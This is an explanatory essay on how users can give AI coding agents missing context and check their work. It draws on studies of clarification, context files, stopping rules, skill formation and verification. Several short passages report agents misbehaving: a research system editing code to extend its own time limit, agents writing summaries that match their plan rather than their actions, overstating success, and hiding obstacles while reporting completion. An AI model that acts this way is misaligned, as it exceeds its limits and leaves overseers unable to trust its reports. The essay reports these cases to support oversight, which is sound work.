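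A more elaborate prompt can make an agent check whether a request is complete. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) had models rate the incompleteness of the user's request from 0 to 1 before each action, and ask for clarification at 0.5 or above. Any request for clarification revealed the full goal, so the experiment tested whether agents noticed that information was missing, but not whether they chose good questions. Across five models, this prompt distinguished incomplete requests from complete ones better than prompts that asked only for the agent's confidence in its next action. But the average success rate over all tasks was 27.0 per cent, compared with 28.6 per cent for the simplest of those prompts. In some failed runs, the agent spent much of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task.

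How often GPT-5.1 noticed missing information depended heavily on the type of gap. In simulated household tasks, where an incomplete request might tell the agent to put a mug "somewhere", it asked about 48 per cent of the incomplete requests, and 94 per cent of the requests it asked about were incomplete. In shopping tasks, where the incomplete requests lacked details such as colour or material, it asked about only 10.5 per cent of them, and most of the requests it asked about were complete. An agent can start shopping for a shirt under a certain price without knowing the colour or material, just as it can start work on a task without knowing the constraints.

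It makes sense to invite an agent's questions, but not to rely on them for anything the user already knows and could write down. In the sessions with people, a third of first plans failed when the agent had to ask for the hidden facts, compared with about one in 16 when it had them from the start. For example, a dispatcher who knows about vehicle 1's deadline should put it in the request.

For the remaining questions, the user can ask the agent what each answer would change, as in a blind spot pass. The user has a reason to answer if the agent replies, for example, "If vehicle 1 has to be back by ten, I will give its last passenger to vehicle 2." None of these experiments tested this instruction, and an agent may be wrong about what would change its plan, but an agent that has a solver or can draft both versions can check.

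The agent should also ask one or two broad questions, such as "What is different about today?" The rules of Ask2Decide did not allow broad questions, but they may bring out facts about things the agent didn't know existed. Specific questions can then remind the user of facts that the broad ones missed.

When a user rejects an agent's plan, they should say why. A dispatcher who says "Vehicle 1 has to be back by ten" instead of "that won't work" uses only a few more words and gives the agent information it can use immediately. The dispatcher could then ask the agent which other return times would change the route, because the first error they notice may not be the only one.

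## Handling what comes up during the work, and checking it afterwards

Mistakes are usually quicker to correct before the work starts than afterwards, so Anthropic recommends one more step after the interviews and prototypes, in which the agent writes an *implementation plan* and the user reviews it. The agent will still run into things that neither side foresaw. The user needs a way to deal with these during the work, and a way to check the result that doesn't rely only on the agent's own account.

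### A plan that starts with the doubtful parts

A plan usually follows the order of the work, so the reader may reach the one debatable decision after three pages of routine steps. Anthropic's sample prompt asks for a different order. The agent leads with the decisions the user is most likely to change, such as how the program stores its data, how its parts connect and what people will see on the screen. The routine reorganisation of code goes at the bottom. For the invoice export, an invented plan might read:

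> 1. "This year's invoices" means those dated April to March, whenever the client paid.
> 2. Cancelled invoices stay in the file, with a column for filtering them out.
> 3. The button goes on the invoice page, where everyone with a login can see it.
> …
> 11. Reuse the existing query that looks up a client's invoices.

The developer accepts the first two and objects to the third, because only the accounts team should be able to download every invoice. Correcting this takes one sentence now, but would take more work once other code depends on the button.

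The order is only the agent's guess at what the user will care about. Item 11 looks mechanical, but it is the most important line in the plan if that query caused the leak that made colleagues withdraw the earlier export. It makes sense to ask the agent to put first anything that touches private data or would be hard to reverse, however routine it looks.

Shihipar then starts a fresh session, as Anthropic also recommends after an interview, and attaches the plan, the specification and any prototype. The plan should list rejected options with a reason for each, because an agent that never saw the developer reject the idea of a button for everyone could easily suggest it again.

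### Whether more standing context helps

A new session also reads the project's context file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether these files help agents finish programming tasks. It used 300 tasks from well-known projects without a context file, and 138 from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written one. Agents built from four combinations of model and harness attempted each task without a file and with one generated by a language model. On the 138 tasks, the agents also tried the developers' own file.

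Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5 percentage points on the first set and raised costs by 20 per cent. On the second set, they lowered success by 2 points and raised costs by 23 per cent. The developers' files raised success by 2.4 points and costs by up to 19 per cent. None of these changes in success was statistically significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones.

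The agents did respond to the context files. They used a tool called uv 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the cost. Most of the context files described how the project was laid out, but these descriptions did not help agents find the relevant code sooner. One small model spent several steps searching for the context file and reading it, although the harness had already put it in the model's context.

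The experiment is weaker evidence about unknown knowns than it may seem. Many of the original task descriptions were vague, so Gloaguen and colleagues had a language model rewrite them to include the expected behaviour and a precise specification. This made the tests fair, but it also removed gaps that a context file might have filled. The tests also don't measure whether the code follows the team's conventions, and getting agents to follow them is one of the main reasons for having a context file.

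Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found that context files had no measurable effect on success in 288 runs with Claude Code and Codex on 17 tasks. In the failures that came closest to passing, the agents had mostly made small implementation errors that no fact in the file would have prevented. But the experiment was so small that, by Khatri's calculation, it would have missed even a 30-point effect 43 per cent of the time.

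One exploratory result from the same experiment is more useful for deciding what to write. One project's file included a warning that the full test suite took more than 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.67 times per attempt without the warning, and 2.44 times with the whole file in its instructions. The average time per attempt fell from 2,689 to 2,066 seconds. This comes from only five tasks, and Codex showed no such saving, but one would expect such a warning to help because an agent can't tell how slow the tests are by reading them.

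Gloaguen and colleagues advise including only requirements that the project's existing documentation doesn't cover. By that standard, the file should include "our financial year starts in April" but not a description of the folders.

### Implementation notes

Neither a plan nor a context file can cover what the agent discovers halfway through. Anthropic suggests having it keep *implementation notes*, a temporary file of the decisions it makes. If an unexpected case forces the agent off the plan, the sample prompt tells it to pick the conservative option, log it under "Deviations" and keep going. The prompt leaves the format open. An entry for the invoice export might look like this:

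> This is the third deviation from the plan, which called for one column of amounts in pounds. Of this year's 2,310 invoices, 14 are in euros, and the database has no exchange rates. I kept those amounts in euros, added a currency column, and gave the euro invoices their own total. I didn't convert them at today's rate because the total would no longer match the bank statement. Removing the currency column and the second total from the export settings would undo this. Does the accounts team have an exchange rate it always uses?

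The developer can check this in under a minute. It names the rejected option, so they don't need to suggest it, and the line on how to undo the choice shows that little depends on it. A note that said only "Handled currency issue" would also be true, but it would be almost useless to the developer.

The "conservative" option is better read as the one that loses no information, affects the fewest other things and is easiest to reverse, while still serving the stated purpose. It is not always the one with the least new code. Leaving the 14 invoices out would have been simpler than adding a column, but accounts would have received an incomplete file that looked complete. An agent can identify the conservative option only if it knows the purpose, so the plan should repeat that purpose.

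### When the agent should stop instead

An agent should not carry on when its next action would be hard to undo, would fall outside its permissions, or would change the goal.

*Invented discoveries during work on the invoice export*

| What the agent finds | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Fourteen invoices are in euros | Log it and continue |
| Duplicate rows distort the total, and deleting them from the live database would be the quickest fix | Stop, because the deletion is hard to undo |
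| Older invoices are in an archive, and a colleague's settings file contains the password | Stop, because nobody gave the agent access to the archive |
| The accounting program can read the database directly | Stop, because the company may not need an export |

Sending anything outside the organization counts as hard to undo, because an agent can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't take back an email that a client has read.

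The second situation includes working around a limit as well as openly breaking one. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, give the example of The AI Scientist, a system from Sakana AI that runs its own experiments. When experiments ran past the time limit its developers had set, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. If this were logged as a deviation, a reviewer might take it for a sensible way around an obstacle and miss that the time limit was an instruction.

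A change of goal is the easiest of the three to miss, because every step towards the old goal still works. In terms of the value of information, the agent should ask because a wrong guess would waste the entire job. An instruction covering all three could read:

> If you have to depart from the plan, choose the option that is easiest to undo and still serves the purpose, log it, and carry on. Stop and ask me first if the next step can't be undone, needs access I haven't given you, or would change what the accounts team receives. While you wait, work on parts that don't depend on my answer.

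An agent that stops at every surprise can make its user less careful. Willison points to confirmation fatigue, in which people who have to click "OK" every few steps stop paying attention to what they are approving. Unnecessary stops also irritate users. Cat Wu told Willison that users dislike it when Claude Code finishes two parts of five and asks whether to continue.

The rule also works only if the agent recognises the situation, and the agents in AM-Bench seldom asked about missing constraints. For the worst mistakes, it is again safer to restrict permissions, for example by giving the agent an account that can't delete invoices.

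### How often work stops in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how often Claude and its users stop the work. It draws on Claude Code sessions and on a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Only 0.8 per cent of the sampled actions appeared irreversible, so a rule to stop before such actions would not interrupt most work. At that rate, though, a job of 500 actions would still stop about four times.

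A turn in Claude Code is a stretch of work that ends when Claude finishes or asks something, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. A log is most useful for these long turns, since nobody is likely to watch for 45 minutes.

Users with about 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users in about 9 per cent. But experienced users also let it act without approval more often: new users turned on automatic approval for everything in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions in more than 40 per cent. Anthropic attributes this to people moving from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also take on harder jobs, which need more correction.

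Claude stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

*The most common reasons for stopping that Anthropic reports, in per cent of each kind of stop*

| Why Claude stopped | % | Why users interrupted | % |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35 | To correct Claude or tell it technical facts it lacked | 32 |
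| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21 | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17 |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13 | They had enough help to go on alone | 7 |
| To request credentials or access | 12 | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7 |
| To get approval before acting | 11 | To change the requirements | 5 |

About a third of interruptions supplied something Claude lacked or had wrong, so its own questions don't catch everything. Anthropic acknowledges that the figures can't show whether Claude stopped at the right moments. Claude also did the classifying, and privacy rules prevented staff from reading the sessions to check it. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, before the current models.

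Anthropic concludes that users don't have to approve every action as long as they can intervene when it matters. Passi and Singh, who studied people testing agents in a computational biology laboratory, argue that a pause button doesn't help unless the user can tell what the agent has done and when to press it. The two positions are compatible, but a higher interruption rate alone doesn't show that users can intervene when it matters.

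### When an answer comes too late

An agent that logs a question and carries on may get its answer hours later. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such delays harm the work, using 84 incomplete requests from LHAW. The agents could not ask questions, and the researchers supplied the missing information in a message that began "By the way, I should have mentioned". They inserted it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of the number of actions the same model needed when given the full request.

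The idea behind the experiment is that an agent commits itself as it works. Let *C(t)* be the share of its actions up to time *t* that depended on the missing information. Then

value of an answer at *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C(t)*)

If 40 per cent of the agent's actions so far depended on the missing information, the answer is worth at most 60 per cent of what it would have been worth at the start. The formula assumes those actions cannot be undone. Gulati and colleagues expected a missing goal to commit the agent quickly, since the goal affects everything that follows, and a missing input, such as which file to use, to commit it more gradually.

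*Percentage of tasks in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, by when the missing information arrived*

| Benchmark and missing information | Full request | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 40 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 25 | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 71 | 46 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
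| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10 per cent of the way through a task was nearly as good as knowing it from the start, but by 30 per cent most of the benefit had gone. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so 10 per cent means after the first or second action. On the software repairs in SWE-Bench Pro, late answers still helped a good deal. According to the paper's abstract, any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer, but the paper's results on SWE-Bench Pro contradict this for every kind of information. A plausible reason for the difference between the benchmarks is that an agent can rewrite code it has just written, so less of its work is irreversible.

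The groups are small (18 combinations of task and model for goals on MCP-Atlas), and chance clearly affects the scores, since a late answer scored 100 and the full request only 83. On the third benchmark, TheAgentCompany, agents failed so often even with full information that timing made little visible difference. MCP-Atlas can't show whether timing matters for constraints, because success was 12 per cent both with the full request and without the constraint.

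In 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany, the agents decided for themselves whether and when to ask questions, and they asked late or never. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 per cent of sessions, on average 43 per cent of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 per cent, at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

So the user should settle the goal before the work starts. Questions about inputs can wait a little, and waiting is sometimes better because the agent may find the answers in the files. The user should also state constraints at the start. Although the benefit of knowing them fell only gradually as they were given later in this experiment, an agent that learns of a limit halfway through may already have broken it.

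These results are also a reason to read the notes during the work, not only at the end. If the developer looks at the file after the first half-hour and sees that the agent has taken "accounts" to mean customer accounts, they can correct it before most of the work is done. The agent didn't stop because it hadn't detected anything unexpected.

### Explaining the finished work

Anthropic suggests combining the prototype, specification and notes into an *explainer* once the work is done, with a demonstration at the top, for the people who have to approve the work. Reviewers often start with the same unknowns the user had, and experts want to see that the user has dealt with the problems they would expect. For the export, the head of accounts could start with a short recording of the button in use, then read about the euro invoices. The head of security would turn to the section on who can press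 the button.

The user may need an explanation too. Shihipar finds that after a long session, the agent has often done more than he realised. Reading the list of changed lines gives him only a light understanding, because much of the effect depends on code that hasn't changed. So he asks for a report on the changes with a quiz at the bottom, and he merges the work (adds it to the shared code) only after he gets a perfect score.

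The quiz is much more useful when its questions test whether the developer understands what the program does. One such question is "A client pays a March invoice in May. Which year's file contains it?", and the developer can check the answer by running the program. "Which file contains the export function?" only tests memory for a detail they can look up. It helps to ask for questions that test understanding, with at least one for every deviation in the notes, and for the answers to stay hidden until the developer has replied.

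### What delegating does to understanding

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people who work with AI understand the result. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with Trio, as fast as they could. A random half had a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the whole answer if asked. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI.

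In Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), the group with AI averaged 50 per cent on a quiz and the group without it averaged 67 per cent. The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The difference was about three quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). It was widest on questions about finding faults, perhaps because the group without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this could easily have been chance. Some of its members spent up to 11 minutes writing questions for the AI.

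Participants used the assistant in very different ways, which the averages don't show. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the participants into six patterns of use.

*Ways of using the assistant, with the average results that Shen and Tamkin report*

| Pattern | People | Minutes | Quiz score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86 |
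| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 | 68 |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 | 65 |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 | 39 |
| Started with questions, then handed over the rest | 4 | 22 | 35 |
| Had the AI find and fix the errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 | 24 |

The first and fourth patterns look almost the same until the code is finished. Unlike those in the fourth, the two people in the first then asked about the code, which is close to what an explainer and a quiz are meant to make a user do. But two people are hardly any evidence. The participants also chose their own way of working, so those who asked good questions may have been the ones who would have understood Trio anyway. Anthropic makes no causal claim about the habits.

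The trial also did not test quizzes as a way of learning. It used a quiz to measure understanding immediately after the task, so the result is weak evidence of what people remembered a month later. The assistant answered questions in a chat and did not carry out the job as an agent. Anthropic expects agents to have a larger effect on learning, which is reasonable because people using agents have even less reason to look at the code.

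Later work suggests the same. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants worked alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who had requested help did worse once it was gone, and they requested more of it when it cost them less. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) says controlled studies have repeatedly found that AI can improve immediate results while people's unaided ability stays flat or falls, and that much depends on how people interact with it.

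Not everyone needs to understand the work they delegate. The parent can use a good hotel list without learning how the agent compiled it. The developer will have to repair the export when it breaks, and so has more reason to spend 20 minutes on a report and a quiz.

### What a quiz cannot reveal

A perfect score shows that the developer understands the agent's account of the work. But the agent writes both the report and the questions from what it believes it did, so both can omit the same thing. For example, the agent may never have noticed that the company records refunds as separate credit notes. The agent's own notes would then contain no deviation, its report would describe a complete export, and none of its questions would cover refunds. The developer could answer them all correctly even though the total was wrong.

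An agent may also leave out or misstate things it did encounter. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' closing summaries with the record of their actions in 5,851 real programming sessions. A summary mentioned about one action in eleven, and someone working from it alone could reconstruct roughly a fifth of the record. Much of this omission is harmless, since readers don't need to know about every file the agent opened. But summaries were no less detailed in sessions where a person later had to correct the work, so readers can't use the level of detail to spot problems. The further an agent strayed from its plan, the more its summary tended to resemble the plan instead of what it had done. This is a good reason to log deviations as they happen, although the study did not test such logs.

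Some of the reports agents give on their work are false. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) collected cases in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or had no support. Of 339 such claims, 69.3 per cent overstated how well the task had gone. The rest misreported what the agent had observed, misattributed evidence or gave faulty technical explanations. The method finds only claims that users challenged, so it can't show how common false reports are and probably misses the convincing ones.

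Model developers also look for this problem. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models for false claims of completion and acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on claims from its subagents (helper agents) without verifying them. OpenAI lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours of GPT-5.6. The same paper describes an experiment in which Guo and colleagues made tasks impossible with broken tools, missing files or decoy sources, and found that agents would conceal the obstacle and report success.

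### Checks that do not depend on the agent's account

The best check is often to compare the output with information from outside the project. Accounts wanted the export so they could compare it with the bank statement. The developer can do the same before anyone relies on the file, and would immediately see that the refunds are missing.

Tests are the next check, but they are independent only if their expected results come from somewhere other than the finished code. An agent that writes code in which the year starts in January will write a test that expects the same. Before the work begins, the developer can supply a few cases, such as an invoice dated 31 March, one dated 1 April and one with a refund, and say what should happen to each. They should also check that the agent hasn't changed those cases.

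An agent's result can look correct even when its method was wrong. In the laboratory that Passi and Singh studied, agents sometimes appeared to complete a task, but closer review showed that they had used a shortcut or misaligned data. An agent told that the export must match the bank statement could make it match by dropping the invoices that don't fit, so somebody has to check how it reached the total.

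A second agent in a fresh session can do this check. It receives the original request and the changed code but not the notes, the report or the first agent's reasoning. The developer might ask it to describe what the code does, list what could go wrong and show how to reproduce each fault. It should see the notes only after it has answered. Anything on its list that the notes don't mention is either a false alarm or something the first agent missed, and trying to reproduce the fault will usually show which. Two sessions of the same model may miss the same faults, so a different model is preferable. Neither agent will know about the refunds practice if the accounts team has never written it down, so the team's members should try the export themselves.

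The Claude Code team combines such checks. Shihipar and Wu told Willison that an automated reviewer examines every change, and that a named person must approve changes to the most important parts of the code. Over more than six months, the team has gradually stopped requiring human review for less critical parts, but only for files where the automated reviewer had caught every problem. When a faulty change causes an incident, the team adds it to the cases it tests the reviewer on. Shihipar and Wu gave no figures for how many faults the reviewer still misses.

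Passi and Singh warn that a highly reliable agent can be harder to supervise than an unreliable one, because people relax. Deciding on the checks before the work starts partly guards against this, because the developer is less tempted to skip checking the export against the bank statement when the export looks perfect.

After the checks, the implementation notes can also help with the next attempt, which is partly why Anthropic keeps them. Most entries will be of no interest by then. But if the accounts department replies that it always converts euros at the rate on the invoice date, the developer can move that into the context file in one line, since no agent could find it in the code.

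## How far the procedure as a whole has been tested

A developer who followed all of Anthropic's advice on the invoice export would run a blind spot pass, react to prototypes, answer an interview, review a plan, read the agent's notes and pass a quiz before merging the code. None of the studies cited so far compared this whole procedure with ordinary prompting or tested whether the four categories help people write better requests. Such a test may exist, but neither Anthropic's guide nor Shihipar's talk mentions one.

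The closest experiments, those with GATE, Co-STORM and Ask2Decide, each tested a single step. The steps overlap, so adding up their separate benefits would probably overstate the benefit of the full procedure. For example, the mock-ups for the head of accounts revealed facts that an interview might also have found, so a user who does both may spend effort getting some of the same information twice.

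### The field guide's own evidence

Anthropic's guide describes one expert's experience. Shihipar uses Claude Code constantly and watches skilled colleagues use it, so he is well placed to notice what helps. But he also works on Claude Code, and the guide doesn't compare his techniques with anything else. For example, he asked for a lesson on colour grading and was happy with the launch video, but nobody knows how the video would have turned out without the lesson.

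A user who is pleased with a result after long preparation might have been just as pleased without it, as another of his videos suggests. He told Willison that he gave Fable the raw video, audio and slides from a conference talk and asked it in a single prompt to edit them together. Where a software-update message covered part of the slide recording, the agent used the original slides instead. It also kept him in the frame as he paced about the stage. He was ready to publish the result, though he had apparently used neither an interview nor a blind spot pass. The two cases don't settle the question, because editing a talk leaves fewer choices open than making a launch film.

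The Claude Code team's own tests don't show whether the procedure as a whole works. Cat Wu told Willison that they start by giving Claude a complete task definition and the full codebase, then check whether it fixes the problem and passes the tests. That can't show whether a technique helps people supply what a request leaves out. Shihipar said the tool for asking users questions was hard to evaluate, partly because people's preferences differ, so the team relied mostly on using it themselves. The team also releases a feature only if enough Anthropic employees keep using it. Continued use is good evidence that people like a feature but weaker evidence that it improves their work.

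In his talk, Shihipar called working with these models "closer to a biology than a physics", meaning that people learn by observing them and don't yet know all the rules. On that view, his techniques are promising hypotheses from someone with a lot of practice.

### Is the user now the bottleneck?

Shihipar says Claude Fable 5 is the first model with which his own ability to clarify unknowns limits the quality of the work. Taken literally, this means a clearer request would improve the result more than a better model would. By contrast, Wu told Willison that users should try to be specific, but that Anthropic teaches Claude to make good assumptions when they aren't. If that training worked perfectly, a vague request would get as good a result as a specific one.

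Both of them can be right, because the number of wrong guesses also depends on how many decisions the user leaves open:

wrong guesses = open decisions × chance that a guess is wrong

Suppose, with invented figures, that an older model does a small job with 40 open decisions and gets 15 per cent of them wrong, which makes 6 errors. A newer model takes on a larger job with 300 open decisions and gets only 4 per cent wrong, which makes 12. The newer model makes much better assumptions, but its user has twice as many errors to prevent. Training also can't help much with facts that only the user knows.

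Earlier results suggest that the claim holds for some models and tasks but not others. GPT-6.1 Sol needed only the missing facts to plan well in Ask2Decide, but the small model Qwen3-8B failed most of its tasks even with complete requests.

Even with Fable, a clear request doesn't seem to fix everything. Wu said that when she writes a detailed specification, the feature usually behaves as she wants, but the spacing may be off and the design still isn't delightful. She wants future models to have better taste. A more detailed request might correct the spacing, but a user who has to specify every margin is making up for a weakness in the model.

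According to the guide, when a long task comes back wrong, users probably need to spend more time on their unknowns or on a plan that can adapt to them. This claim is hard to refute because users can nearly always find something the request left out. A user can test it by adding the missing fact and running the task again several times in fresh sessions. If the agent now succeeds, the missing fact probably caused the failure. If it keeps failing, the cause is more likely the model or its tools. A larger experiment could test two models on a vague and a clear version of each request, to compare how much the model and the wording affect the results.

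### What 400,000 sessions show

The largest body of evidence about real users is Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which analysed about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions from roughly 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. Claude read each transcript, listed the meaningful decisions and classed them as planning (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as finished) or execution (such as which files to change). On average, people made about 70 per cent of the planning decisions and 20 per cent of the execution decisions.

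This fits the idea that users mostly contribute knowledge of what they want. But the figures only show who made the decisions, not who should have made them. The classifier can also count only decisions that leave some trace in the transcript, so the figures probably miss dangers that neither the user nor Claude considered.

Claude also rated how expert each user seemed at the task, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. Users didn't need programming skill to be rated as experts. In one of Anthropic's examples, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert because they know exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notice when it mishandles an unusual case.

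*Results by the user's apparent expertise, in per cent of sessions. "Verified success" requires firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's explicit confirmation.*

| Result | Novices | More expert users |
|---|---|---|
| At least partial success | 77 | 91–92 (intermediate and above) |
| Verified success | 15 | 28–33 (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success after running into trouble | 60 | 80–81 (intermediate and above) |
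| Verified success after running into trouble | 4 | 15 (experts) |
| Failed after trouble, with no code written | 19 | 5–7 (everyone except novices) |

Most of the improvement comes between novice and intermediate, which is encouraging for anyone planning to learn the basics of a field before delegating work in it. Occupation mattered less. Among sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34 per cent of the time and everyone else 29 per cent.

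To make the comparison fairer, Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, subject, month and estimated value, and separated users in software jobs from the rest. A more basic problem is that Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcript. When a session goes well, the user's directions may look more precise in hindsight. Users who confirm that something works also add evidence of verified success, whether or not they have more expertise. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone used the code afterwards.

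The analysis didn't cover whether people had used blind spot passes, interviews or prototypes. It suggests that people who understand their problem get better results, but not that half an hour of questions can give a novice the understanding of an intermediate user. The data also end before Fable's release.

### Unwritten knowledge in METR's trial

Random assignment avoids some of these problems. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in projects on which they had worked for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. Most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

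In one trial, tasks took 19 per cent longer when developers could use AI. The trial is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of what AI can do, but one explanation for the slowdown bears directly on unknown knowns. Developers said the AI lacked their undocumented knowledge of the code, behaved like a new contributor and made edits in the wrong places. One developer explained that a line had to stay to keep the code compatible with older versions in an odd case. The model lacked this context, which was "very hard to give".

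Becker and colleagues list this missing knowledge among five factors that probably contributed to the slowdown. They base this on what developers told them, and didn't test what would happen if the AI had the knowledge. The trial therefore can't show how much time an interview would have saved, or whether a developer would have remembered the compatibility problem when asked.

The trial also gives a reason to be careful about relying on personal experience. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Someone who feels that interviews save time could be equally mistaken. Shihipar's testimony about quality is less affected, because he can look at the finished work, whereas nobody can observe how long the same job would have taken another way.

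METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI reduced the time per task by 18 per cent for developers from the first trial (confidence interval from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase) and by 4 per cent for new recruits (from a 15 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase).

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true benefit is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they would have to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of developers said they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Others found it hard to record their time because they worked on something else while an agent was running. In any case, both experiments compared using AI with not using it, whereas a test of the field guide has to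 compare different ways of using it.

### What experiments with human analysts add

Researchers have been comparing ways of finding out what people need since long before AI agents. Dieste and Juristo (2011), in *Systematic review and aggregation of empirical studies on elicitation techniques*, started with 564 publications and kept 26, which reported 30 studies of 43 techniques. The studies differed too much for the usual statistical methods of combining results, so the reviewers looked for agreement between roughly comparable experiments. They ended up with 17 conclusions about interviews and three other techniques:

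- *laddering*, in which the analyst arranges what the person says into a hierarchy
- *sorting*, in which the person groups items, often on cards
- *protocol analysis*, in which the person describes their thinking while doing a task

*Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Davis, Dieste and colleagues, 2006), an earlier review from the same research programme, concluded that interviews, preferably structured ones, were among the most effective techniques. *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (Dieste, Lopez and Ramos) added nine papers, and interviews still came out best overall, with laddering close behind. But only three of the nine contributed to the combined results. Some of the others were too poor in quality, and some tested things too different to combine.

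In a structured interview, the analyst works from prepared questions or topics. *Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness* (Aranda, Dieste and colleagues) describes an experiment with 30 participants in which novices who used structured interviews extracted more business rules than experienced analysts who used unstructured ones. This suggests that structure can matter more than experience, so it would be worth testing whether an agent interviews better with a list of topics than with an instruction to ask about "anything ambiguous".

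Aranda and colleagues ran 12 experiments with 124 analysts and counted how many concepts, rules and processes each correctly recovered. In unfamiliar fields, no type of experience they examined made a difference. In familiar fields, interviewing experience helped, but analysts with more professional experience overall did slightly worse. They also describe research by Hadar and others in which knowledge of the field usually helped, although some knowledgeable analysts skipped questions whose answers seemed obvious, through overconfidence or lack of time. An agent that knows a lot about holidays could also skip such questions.

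These results come from people questioning other people, who usually know their own field well. The studies compare one way of questioning with another, so they can't show that an interview beats a carefully written request. Recovering more requirements also doesn't guarantee a better product, particularly if neither person has thought of what is missing.

### A trial that would test the procedure

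A direct test would give all participants the same agent and vary only how they work with it. This should reduce METR's recruitment problem, since nobody would have to give up AI. Participants would bring their own tasks, because a task written by researchers has a known answer and may not contain anything the participant takes for granted.

*Proposed groups for a trial of the field guide*

| Group | What the user does |
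|---|---|
| Ordinary prompting | Writes a request and corrects the result as they normally would |
| Four categories | Sorts what they know and don't know into the categories, then writes the request |
| Blind spot pass | Has the agent report what they have failed to consider |
| Prototypes | Reacts to several rough versions |
| Interview | Answers the agent's questions before it starts |
| Plan | Reviews a plan that begins with the doubtful decisions |
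| Implementation notes | Reads the agent's record of deviations during the work |
| Full procedure | Uses all the techniques that suit the task |

Before random assignment, each participant would describe their tasks in a sentence or two and rate how well they know the area. The descriptions should be short because writing detailed criteria for success would lead even the ordinary group to start discovering its unknowns.

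Every group should have the same total time, because otherwise the techniques might do better merely because people put more effort into them. If the limit is an hour of the user's attention per task, someone who spends 15 minutes on an interview has 45 left for everything else, while someone prompting normally can use the full hour to write, inspect and try again. The researchers should measure attention from screen recordings, since METR's developers had so much trouble reporting their own time. They should also give each group's agent the same computing limit, since making four prototypes uses more computing than making one.

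The user would then say whether they accept the result as it stands. Only they know whether it is what they wanted, but they also know which technique they used, and after answering 12 questions they may want the effort to have been worthwhile. So experts should also judge the finished work, without seeing the conversation or notes or knowing which group it came from. They would look for serious faults that the user may never have considered. A quiz would change the work only if it revealed a fault, so a trial of quizzes should measure understanding instead, preferably some weeks later.

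How many tasks would this take? Suppose users accept half of the results from ordinary prompting, and the researchers want to detect a rise to 65 per cent. Let *p₁* and *p₂* be these two rates. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, the number of tasks in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

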